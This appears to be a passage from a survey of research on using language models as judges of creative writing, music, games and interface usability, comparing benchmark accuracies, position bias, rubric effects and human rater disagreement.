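| Doubao-1.5-Pro | 68.7% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.7% | 62.7% |
| Claude Opus 4, with reasoning | 61.0% | 56.0% |
| OpenAI o3, high effort | 48.1% | 42.0% |
| Average of all 14 general LLMs | 55.5% | 52.0% |
| Average of the four sequence classifiers | 52.3% | 53.1% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B (generative) | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B (generative) | 62.5% | 62.6% |
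| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B (generative) | 81.8% | 73.3% |

Ying and colleagues report that the general LLMs averaged 53.9% over both languages, close to the 50% expected from guessing, but individual models differed. On 1,200 pairs, a judge that guessed would almost always score between 47% and 53%, so the preferences of Doubao-1.5-Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro partly match the annotators'. o3's 42.0% in Chinese is too far below 50% to come from guessing. Either o3 tended to prefer the texts that the annotators rejected, or the order of the two texts skewed its choices.

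The results include no human judge for comparison, but the selection rule gives a rough idea of how well a person could score. At least two of three annotators preferred the winner in every pair, so on average they agreed with the final verdicts at least two thirds of the time. Someone who had not scored the texts would probably agree less often than the annotators did, so 100% is not a realistic target for a judge.

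The benchmark also doesn't completely remove differences in length. In English, the lengths of the preferred texts have a standard deviation of about 1,802, compared with 593 for the rejected ones. Closely matched pairs would have similar spreads, so some pairs must differ a lot in length, and a judge could gain or lose accuracy just by preferring longer writing.

### Whether a trained judge can learn taste

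The study's summary reports that generative reward models reach 81.8% and suggests that judging taste may require explicit reasoning. But that figure comes from one model in one language. The other two generative models scored 56.8% and 62.5% in English, below the best general LLM. General LLMs with built-in reasoning did no better than those without it. Reasoning before the verdict can't fully explain the 81.8% score if most of the judges that reason benefit little from it.

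*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) also reports a much lower score for RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B on WritingPreferenceBench, at 59.8%, which is 22 points below the original result. For RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B, the two studies' scores are close, at 57.4% and 56.8%. With this many pairs, a 22-point difference can't be due to chance, and the later paper doesn't discuss it. Answer order might explain part of it, because swapping the answers changed the same model's accuracy on another benchmark by 11.9 points. The original tables may also contain errors, since two different sequence classifiers have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres.

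The best model in the later test, Rubric-ARM, writes a rubric for each request and then applies it. It scored 63.2%, which is above chance but below the scores Ying and colleagues reported for Doubao-1.5-Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two general LLMs that were not in the later test. So there is no solid evidence on this benchmark that a specially trained judge beats a good general one.

A model may still be able to learn taste. According to *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026), the RM-R1 models learn to evaluate against rubrics by imitating chains of reasoning and then through reinforcement learning. In the later test, creative writing is described as outside the training of all the reward models compared. Their scores therefore show how well general training carries over to creative writing, and a model trained on thousands of choices between stories might do better.

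*StoryAlign* (2026) describes a dataset of 43,827 human-labelled pairs of creative texts. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) mentions an earlier benchmark on which trained reward models beat general LLMs at judging creative writing. It trains its own judges on readers' votes for Reddit stories. Such votes are easy to collect, but they reflect the tastes of the readers who vote. Ying and colleagues point out that a story's votes also depend on its popularity and on when its author posted it.

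The experiments with Reddit stories also give a reason not to choose a judge by its accuracy alone. Judges that reasoned before answering were better than judges that answered immediately at predicting which story had won more votes. But when the researchers used the judges to train a writing model, the judges that answered immediately led to better stories, as rated by a larger model trained on the same kind of votes. The larger model also answered immediately, so it may have favoured stories produced by training with similar judges. Training with either kind of judge made the stories more alike in style.

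### Newer judges, longer texts and rubrics

*Fabula* (2026) reports that in late 2023 LLMs could not evaluate writing using tests designed for creative work. Newer judges do better than chance, but often only slightly. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduced LongJudgeBench, which includes 263 pairs of texts from WritingPreferenceBench. The texts average about 3,500 tokens. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, with and without a rubric.

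The last column below is not from the study. It estimates how accurate each judge was on the pairs where its verdict stayed the same in both orders. When a judge changes its verdict with the order, it is right once and wrong once, so such pairs contribute 50% to its accuracy. If $f$ is the share of these pairs and $a$ the accuracy on the others, then

$$\text{overall accuracy} = (1 - f)\,a + \frac{f}{2}$$

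| Judge | No rubric | With a rubric | Verdict changed with order | Accuracy on stable verdicts (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 63.9% | 63.7% | 21.3% | 68% |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 61.6% | 60.7% | 16.0% | 64% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.1% | 57.8% | 17.9% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.8% | 58.6% | 43.0% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4% | 58.4% | 62.0% | 72% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 55.9% | 55.7% | 10.6% | 57% |
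| GPT-5.2 | 52.7% | 57.2% | 46.0% | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1% | 50.8% | 78.7% | 55% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6 have similar overall scores for different reasons. DeepSeek gave a stable verdict on only about 100 pairs, but it was right on roughly 72% of those. A team could run such a judge twice, with the order swapped, and send the pair to a person when the verdicts conflict. This would not help much with Kimi, whose verdicts were stable but matched the annotators' only 57% of the time, mostly because its preferences differ from theirs.

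The rubric changed accuracy by 1.3 points or less for every judge except GPT-5.2, which gained 4.6 points. In the FigmaEval tests of app designs, a detailed rubric raised agreement with designers by 11 points. The most likely reason for the difference is that a rubric mainly helps a judge notice faults, and many of the designs had visible faults. WritingPreferenceBench removes texts with obvious faults, so that help matters less, and a judge instructed to reward originality must still be able to recognise it.

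Length wasn't the main problem either. When Chen and colleagues divided the pairs into four groups by length, accuracy on creative writing did not fall as the texts got longer, and some judges were more accurate on the longer ones.

None of these tests includes the leading models of late 2026, so the best current judges may do better. But results from a related task suggest that newer models aren't automatically better judges. *AttuneBench* (2026) tested how well 11 models predicted which responses people preferred in emotional conversations. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, choosing correctly in 64.6% of pairs. GPT-5.4's rankings correlated slightly negatively with people's (−0.14), and Gemini 3.1 Pro's had almost no correlation (−0.02).

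A judge with modest accuracy on single pairs can still be useful over many pairs, as long as its errors don't all favour the same thing. This may be why people in the experiment by Rajendhran and colleagues preferred stories from a model trained on an LLM judge's scores. A revision loop makes far fewer comparisons, so each wrong verdict matters more.

### Humour and poetry

WritingPreferenceBench has enough pairs of humorous texts to show that LLM judges are bad at choosing the better text in a pair. It has about 205 English pairs and 109 Chinese pairs, inferred from its percentages. The 14 general LLMs averaged 49% in English and 45% in Chinese. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of them in both languages, at 58.5% and 56.9%. RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.9% on the English pairs in the original study but 54.6% in the later test.

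The category consists largely of fan fiction, gaming jokes, internet slang and other subcultural humour, and only four annotators worked on the English texts. Someone outside these subcultures might disagree with the annotators as often as the models did. In the JudgeProfile study, judges comparing pairs of answers agreed strongly about which contained more humour, even when they preferred different answers. Recognising which text has more jokes is easier than deciding which one people will think is better.

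The results for poetry look more encouraging, but they come from very few poems. The general LLMs averaged 65% on 25 English pairs and 56% on 11 Chinese pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 20 of the English pairs correctly.

Accuracy scores from such small groups are unreliable, as the results for scripts show. The same judges averaged 32% on 23 pairs of English scripts and 62% on 11 pairs of Chinese ones. Ying and colleagues attribute these swings to models relying on superficial features of each genre. That may be partly true, but with 25 pairs a single judge's accuracy has a standard error of about 10 points, so much of the variation between genres could be chance. A team that wants a reviewer for poetry would need to test it on considerably more poems than this.

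### Stories scored by people and by a judge

Models wrote both texts in every WritingPreferenceBench pair, whereas *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared human and AI stories. The study used 100 stories by Reddit users and 20 each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2. The readers were 115 volunteers, including academics, students and people with no connection to universities, and 91% were native Italian speakers. The judge was Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024. The volunteers and the model scored the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities without being told who wrote them, and the model scored each quality in a separate session.

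| Quality | People: human stories | People: AI stories | Judge: human stories | Judge: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |

Readers scored the two groups of stories similarly. Only the differences in authenticity and elaboration were statistically significant, and both favoured the AI stories. The judge scored the AI stories significantly higher on all 11 qualities, and its gap was larger than the readers' gap on nine of them. The two gaps were about equal for overall creativity because the judge gave nearly every story full marks.

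The judge gave every AI story 5 out of 5 for creativity, originality and four other qualities. It would be useless in a revision loop, because its scores would not show whether a generator's second draft was better than its first. A pairwise comparison would at least require it to choose between the drafts.

Tutone and colleagues call the judge's leniency self-preference, but Llama wrote none of the stories, so in the terms used here it is a preference for AI text in general. One possible cause is that models give higher scores to predictable writing. In their study, the judge's scores on all 11 qualities tended to be lower for stories that were harder for Llama to predict. But *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that the later stages of a model's training made its writing more predictable while barely changing how much it favored predictable writing as a judge. That study also changed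 its question from which story was "more creative" to which was "better", because the first wording failed in a pilot. A team should therefore test the exact question it plans to ask.

The judge's scores for the human stories also correlated only weakly with readers' scores. The rank correlation was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. Each story had only about 2.2 human ratings, and this noise lowers every correlation. The noise doesn't explain the near-zero correlation for surprise, because the same readers also rated elaboration. The judge's high marks don't explain it either, because its marks for elaboration were even closer to the maximum.

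Readers' and the judge's creativity scores also seemed to reflect different qualities. Readers' scores correlated most strongly with their scores for novelty, originality, surprise and value, while the judge's correlated most strongly with elaboration and were unrelated to surprise. A generator optimized for this judge's creativity score would probably add detail before it added surprising turns.

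The Creativity Index, a formula that measures how much of a text's wording does not appear on the web, would not have worked better. Its correlation with readers' ratings of creativity was just 0.07. A story can be familiar to readers even if many of its sentences are unusual.

The study offered every story in English and Italian, and Gemini 3 Pro translated the human stories. Readers who chose Italian read the human authors in an AI model's wording, which could have made people's scores for the two groups more alike. The human stories also came from amateurs, so the result doesn't mean that people would find AI stories as good as professional fiction. The study used only one judge model, and an old one, so it doesn't show how strongly newer judges favour AI stories.

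### Which readers count

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, show that whether people prefer AI writing can depend on which people a study asks. They recruited 28 writers, nearly all of whom had or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) in creative writing at a leading American programme. The writers and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) wrote passages of 200 to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors. The writers then served as expert judges of each other's passages and the models', and 131 college-educated general readers also served as judges. Three experts and five general readers compared each pair of passages without knowing who had written which, and the majority decided.

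| Source of the AI passage | Experts chose the AI passage for quality | General readers chose the AI passage for quality |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a detailed prompt | 17.3% | 56.0% |
| GPT-4o fine-tuned on the author's books | 62.2% | 68.9% |

The study's summary says that general readers consistently preferred AI writing. But they chose the prompted models' writing in 56% of 150 pairs, which is too close to half to show this, and the paper's results section describes no clear preference. A companion study with the same design, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), is more convincing. Its 516 general readers had a small but reliable preference for the prompted models' writing, equivalent to choosing it about 57% of the time.

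General readers had a kappa of only 0.08 with one another, so two of them would choose the same passage about 55% of the time. The experts' kappa was 0.41, which implies that two of them would agree on roughly 77% of pairs. The 57% therefore doesn't mean that general readers share a standard that experts lack. If kappa is treated as the correlation between two readers, about four experts would reach the 0.70 reliability that consensual assessment usually requires, while general readers would need a panel of about 27 for each pair.

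The groups also gave different reasons. General readers often praised writing that flowed well or was easy to follow. Experts wrote longer explanations and more often discussed the narrator's perspective, particular images, and whether the passage explained too much. One general reader complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for long sentences. The complaint fairly describes that reader's experience, but shortening the sentences would make the imitation worse.

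The experts initially disliked AI writing, but their preference reversed after Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. Before fine-tuning, clichés accounted for about 16% of the link between how detectable a passage was as AI writing and how much the experts disliked it. That effect almost disappeared afterward. A reviewer could usefully look for clichés, but removing them would probably fix only a small part of what the experts disliked.

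The prompted models had received a written description of the author's style and 20 sample passages. Fine-tuning used about 583 times as much text on average. This fits the argument that people learn taste more from examples than from rules. But the fine-tuned system was a generator, and nobody trained a judge in the same way, so we don't know whether a judge would have learned to choose passages as the experts did.

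All three models date from 2024, so these percentages are not current estimates of how good AI writing is. The passages were short imitations, so they didn't test plot or character development. The expert judges came from the same kind of programme as the human writers and may have rewarded habits those programmes teach. Experts from another literary tradition might choose differently.

Neither study tested LLM judges on the passages. The Llama judge's emphasis on detail seems closer to some general readers' taste than to the experts', but this is a guess because the judge and the readers evaluated different texts. A team can check by having general readers and experts rate the same anchor set, then comparing its judge's ratings with each group's.

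As with web pages, the right group to calibrate a reviewer on depends on who the work is for. It is sensible to want a story on the bakery's website to be easy to read, but a literary magazine would have good reason to calibrate its reviewer on its editors' choices, even if most readers would choose differently.

The earlier advice to hide a work's source from raters applies to experts too. When Chakrabarty and Dhillon told 21 of the writers which passages were AI-generated, several began to doubt their criteria. One worried that they had looked mainly for readability and chosen the easier passage over the more unusual one. These doubts may well have been justified, but they could have changed the writers' choices if they had come before the rating.

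## Sound, motion and the feel of use

An LLM judging a short story receives the same words as a human reader. But an LLM judging a song, a game or an order form may receive much less than a person does, because some of the work's quality appears only while someone listens, plays or clicks. Feel is the quality people experience as they use something over time. It covers how controls respond, how a jump lands, whether a melody holds attention, and whether a newcomer can follow a workflow without instructions.

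A still image can't show how a product feels to use. Suppose the bakery's order form deletes the customer's message for the cake whenever the customer changes the delivery date. Every screenshot looks fine, and only someone who writes a message and then changes the date discovers the problem.

A script can time the delay between a key press and a jump, or count frames per second, but these numbers aren't enough to tell how the jump feels. In *Become the Beast* (2026), a study of an exercise game in which players control a tiger with their own bodies, one player liked the controls because "When I want to jump, it jumps". Another felt that the tiger was imitating them and said "it's not that I'm controlling the tiger", a complaint about control rather than speed. According to *Juicy or Dry?* (2025), game designers use "juiciness" to mean plentiful sound, visual effects and vibration in response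 to the player's actions. Juiciness usually makes a game more satisfying, but too much can overwhelm players and make them less keen to continue.

### The argument from perception

The case against letting a model judge feel goes like this:

1. Feel depends on sounds, timing and responses that occur during use.
2. A reviewer bases its verdict on the material it receives, typically code, text and screenshots.
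3. This material leaves out many of those sounds, timings and responses, and the reviewer can't reliably work them out from the rest.
4. A reviewer can't reliably judge a quality that depends on things it neither receives nor can work out.
5. So a reviewer can't reliably judge feel.

The first premise follows from the definition. The second describes how teams usually build reviewers, which a team could change by adding a model that accepts sound or video.

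The third premise is the easiest to attack. A trained musician can read a score and notice a clumsy melody without hearing it. A model can likewise read the notes in a music program's files, or calculate how high a game character can jump. A character that leaves the ground at speed $v$ under gravity $g$ rises by

$$h = \frac{v^2}{2g}$$

A game character that jumps at 12 tiles per second under gravity of 24 tiles per second squared rises three tiles, so a wall four tiles high will stop it. An LLM reviewer can work this out from the code without playing the game, but it would find it much harder to tell whether the jump feels heavy.

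Even if the argument is sound, it shows only that perception is necessary. A model that hears a song may still be unable to tell whether the song is good.

### A silent music review and a jump that felt wrong

The reviewer for Rajasekaran's music program couldn't hear the songs. An agent inside the finished program composed a short song from written requests, setting the tempo and key, writing a melody, building a drum track, adjusting the mixer and adding reverb. Anthropic admits that the agent's composing needs a lot of work. That result fits the argument well, but nobody repeated the run with a reviewer that could hear, so the song may be weak because of the composing model's limits as much as the reviewer's.

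The retro game maker fits less well. Its physics mostly worked, but the character's overlap with the platform "felt intuitively wrong" to Rajasekaran. The reviewer could have caught both this fault and the wall that was too high to jump, because a screenshot can show an overlap and the formula above can show whether a wall is too high. The reviewer could also press keys and play, so either it never tried that jump or it tried and saw nothing worth reporting.

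The program's workflow was also unclear. Users had to create characters and objects before filling a level, but nothing on the screen indicated this, and Rajasekaran found the right order by trial and error. The reviewer could open the same screens, but it had agreed on the contract for each feature before the generator built it, so it probably knew the order already and didn't have to work it out as a newcomer would.

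A judge can therefore fail to match human verdicts because it lacks a signal, because it doesn't use the product as a person would, or because people disagree with each other. Better sensors help with only the first problem.

### How far measurements and recordings can go

A reviewer may not need the experience itself if measurements or recordings contain enough information about it, and some evidence supports this. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025), 246 people estimated how much fun unfamiliar board games would be before playing them. Their ratings were related to three measures calculated from simulated matches: how balanced the game was, how much thinking improved a player's chances, and how long the game lasted.

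Language models have had mixed success at the same task. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, asked models and people to rate 121 strategy games, mostly new variants of tic-tac-toe, with about 20 people per game. Models that reasoned before answering generally came closer to people's ratings of fun, but more advanced models weren't consistently closer. Most of the reasoning covered how challenging a game was, while the share that covered balance ranged from 48% to 86% across models.

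The models had all the information people had, because everyone judged the games from their rules without playing them. People's ratings of some games split into two groups, which most models failed to predict. The shortfall therefore comes partly from disagreement among people and partly from how models weigh a game's features. Since the ratings were predictions, the study provides little evidence about how the games felt to play.

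Recordings are good evidence of what happened in a game. In *PlaySuite* (2026), six people and a small video model, Qwen3.5-9B, graded how far players had progressed in 60 gameplay videos. Agreement among the six people, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.624, and adding the model as a seventh rater lowered it only to 0.605.

*GameAnything* (2026) reports the most favourable result for broader quality. Its judge's scores for 40 games correlated at 0.87 with those of two human annotators, and it ranked the six models that had made the games in the same order as they did. But the annotators used the same rubrics and gameplay evidence as the judge. The result therefore shows that a judge can read a recording much as people do, but it does not show whether the recording contains everything a player would notice.

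Agents that play a game themselves can also tell whether it works. In *GUI Agents for Continual Game Generation* (2026), a GPT-5.5 judge clicked through 200 browser games and agreed with human evaluators about 88% to 91% of the time on whether each game met a written standard of correct play. Excellence is harder for them to judge. In *WebGameBench* (2026), an automated evaluator matched human players 85% of the time on whether a game was usable, but only 50% of the time when it also had to separate excellent games from merely usable ones. It marked down 12 games that people had called excellent.

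### Judges that can hear

A judge that accepts audio doesn't necessarily have musical taste. *What Do Audio-Language Judges of Generated Music Listen For?* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested five open models that accept audio. The models rated 2,748 clips, nearly all 30 seconds or shorter, from 31 music generators, and the study compared their scores with ratings by 14 music experts. The models also compared 600 pairs of clips in both orders. The last column shows how often a model chose the same position both times, and so preferred a different clip when the order was reversed.

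| Judge | Correlation with experts on quality | Without the audio | Chose the same position in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.31 | 0.04 | 25% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 78% |
| Music Flamingo | 0.21 | 0.05 | 99% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 0.13 | 0.03 | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.11 | 0.01 | 69% |
| One expert against the others | 0.61 | – | – |

Removing the audio eliminated nearly all of the agreement, so the models were using it. Another test replaced each clip with a different generator's clip for the same prompt, to see which ratings depended on the audio. All five models' ratings of how well the music matched the prompt followed the replacement clip, but only Qwen3-Omni's and Audio Flamingo 3's quality ratings clearly did.

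Even Qwen3-Omni, the best of them, seems to have judged mainly whether the music matched the prompt. Its quality scores followed the experts' ratings of prompt match (with a weight of 0.37) much more closely than their ratings of quality (0.07). Pairing the same clip with the wrong prompt lowered its quality score by about one point on a five-point scale. If the bakery wanted a cheerful jingle, such a judge might score any recognisably cheerful tune highly, even a dull one.

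The wording of the instruction also mattered. Across three versions, Qwen3-Omni's correlation with the experts ranged from 0.13 to 0.31, and Music Flamingo's from 0.00 to 0.25.

Disagreement among experts explains part of the shortfall. When all the clips came from the same generator, one expert's ratings had a correlation of only 0.25 with the average of the others, so a reviewer choosing between several drafts of the jingle would have no firm human standard to match. But experts agreed almost perfectly about which generators were better overall, with a correlation of 0.98, while the five model judges reached only 0.32 to 0.73. The models did receive the sound, so this failure of perception, in the broad sense, calls for better training rather than better audio input.

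The same judges did better on a second collection of 2,399 generated songs, where Qwen3-Omni's correlation with human ratings was 0.67. Those ratings varied more, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. All five judges are open models that run on a single workstation, so larger commercial models may detect more. The judges also received only 30 seconds of each song, which isn't enough to judge whether a melody is still interesting after three minutes.

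### Games that pass the checklist and disappoint players

*AAAWorld* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) had players rate 3D browser games that coding agents built based on the core mechanics of commercial games. Players watched a video of the commercial game, played the new one, usually for a little over a minute, and scored from 0 to 100 how close it came to the original's quality. The study kept 11,794 ratings by 63 screened players, covering 979 versions of the games.

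An agent running GPT-6 Astra also opened each game in a browser and graded it on a 41-item checklist of functions. It gave the games an average of 84.8, while the players gave them 39.9. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.17, and among the 715 versions that scored at least 80 on the checklist, it was 0.03. The agent could use the checklist to identify broken games, but the scores were almost useless for choosing between working ones. Players also graded four separate qualities. Playability, which includes how natural the controls are, was most closely tied to their overall score, followed by visual quality.

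The researchers then asked models to predict the players' scores directly. Some models looked at 16 frames from a recording of a person playing, and others played the game and judged their own session. The table shows the results on games that the trained model had not seen. The last column covers pairs of versions whose player scores clearly differed.

| Reviewer | What it judged | Rank correlation with players | Picked the better version |
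|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | A person's session | 0.38 | 76% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | A person's session | 0.38 | 77% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own session | 0.22 | 54% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Its own session | 0.27 | 61% |
| 9B model trained on players' ratings | Its own session | 0.32 | 70% |

In the two rows for Qwen3.5-35B, the model picked the better version 77% of the time from a person's play session, but did little better than guessing from its own. Its visual ability was the same in both cases, so the difference must come from how it played. A team without a strong game-playing agent might get a better review by giving the reviewer a one-minute recording of a person playing.

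Players also disagreed a lot. The average score from about 12 players had a reliability of 0.73, which implies a correlation of about 0.18 between two individual players. By the formula used earlier for comparing a rater with an average, one player's scores would correlate at about 0.36 with the average of the others, so GPT-6 Astra's 0.38 is roughly as good as one more player. A judge that matched the players' shared opinion exactly could reach about 0.85, so disagreement among players doesn't fully explain the models' lower correlations. These comparisons are rough because the reliability figure comes from a different set of games.

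GPT-6 Astra did surprisingly well with only 16 frames, which are far too few to show how a jump lands. It probably relied on things frames can show, such as whether the player made progress, and these often coincide with good controls.

Zhou and colleagues also tested how different kinds of feedback affect an agent's revisions of games. GPT-6 Astra revised 15 games over three rounds in each of two harnesses. The table shows the average change from the first version to the last.

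| Feedback | Change in players' score | Change in checklist score |
|---|---|---|
| Players' ratings and comments | +5.1 | +2.9 |
| Notes from experienced developers | +3.2 | +2.5 |
| Fixed instructions | −0.3 | +2.3 |
| Checklist reports | −3.4 | +4.0 |

The checklist reports improved checklist scores the most but made the games worse to play. Some of the players who scored the final versions had commented on earlier ones, which could have biased them towards changes they had asked for. When Zhou and colleagues excluded those players, player feedback's lead over checklist reports fell from 8.4 points to 4.3.

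Another study suggests that missing signals matter as well. *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026) compared games by four coding agents, using functional tests, a model that judged recordings, and blind votes by players. Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra tied on the functional tests at about 60 out of 100, but their estimated win rates among players were 26% and 69%. The model's judgments reflected much of that gap, but they also placed Kimi K3's games well above GLM-5.3's, which players slightly preferred.

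The judge saw short, silent clips of key moments, whereas players went through a whole session with sound. Either difference could explain the disagreement, and the study can't separate them. In 86% of the games, the judge scored flow (whether the player knows what is happening and what to do next) higher than control (whether the game responds clearly to each action). Coding agents apparently get menus and instructions right more easily than character movement.

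### Simulated users

Software teams usually test usability by watching people try to complete a task. A simulated user is a model that takes the person's place, often with a description of the kind of person it should represent.

Bougie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *PerceptUI*, trained a model to predict how a particular person would answer a question about a screenshot. When rating websites on qualities such as appearance, trustworthiness and expected ease of use, the model matched the person's exact answer 56% of the time, and its answers correlated with people's at 0.70. The figures for GPT-5 without this training were 39% and 0.48. Replacing a generic description with the participant's own profile raised the trained model's exact matches from 48% to 56%. Some of the disagreement among people therefore depends on who they are, and a simulated user can reproduce it instead of giving an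 average answer.

Predicting what people do is harder. Live tests with users had already shown which design in each of 300 pairs was more effective. The trained model chose that design in both presentation orders only 44% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers note that screenshots don't show delayed feedback, recovery from errors or tasks with several steps. The model falls short mainly because it has no experience of use, and the people who rated the websites' ease of use were also guessing until they had used them.

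Screen recordings capture some of what screenshots omit. In *Usability Analysis of Configurator User Interfaces with Multimodal Large Language Models*, Lubos, Felfernig and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash recordings of 16 product configurators, which let customers design their own shoes, ties or bicycles. The model checked each configurator against 18 criteria and reported 148 problems in total. At least two of three software engineers found the problem plausible in 88.5% of cases.

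That is a good result for a cheap first inspection, but the engineers weren't customers, and the study didn't count the problems that the model missed. Some errors came from perception. The model overlooked a save button that had only an icon and missed subtle changes in the product's picture. It also received only one frame per second, so a brief flicker could fall between frames. One of the researchers made the recordings to demonstrate the configurators' features, so they don't show the hesitation and mistakes of a customer who doesn't know where to click.

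An agent that operates a site can make mistakes, but not necessarily the ones people make. In *Training Computer Use Agents to Assess the Usability of Graphical User Interfaces* (2026), Gao, Reinecke and colleagues had agents click through copies of popular websites, some with planted usability faults, and score each copy. Without special training, agents such as GPT-5-mini and Kimi K2.5 were worse than chance, or only slightly better, at scoring the faulty copies lower. Training on pairs of better and worse sites helped, but the best agent was still far from reliable.

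All three causes of failure appear in this study. The agents sometimes misclicked because of delays in their own software and blamed the website. On real sites, they mistook login checks for usability faults. Each step took about five seconds, so an agent would probably miss a one-second delay in a button's response that a person would notice. Designers agreed only weakly (alpha of 0.31) when they compared pairs of sites without planted faults, which limits how well any agent could match them.

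Simulated users can also be too patient. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 LLM simulators with 451 people who worked through the same 165 tasks with an AI agent. The simulators behaved more alike than people did, gave more information at the start, objected less often when something went wrong, and often gave higher ratings. The study used conversations rather than web pages, but the same behavior would make a simulated customer a poor test of the bakery's order form. It might retype the deleted message and complete the order when a real customer would give up and order elsewhere.
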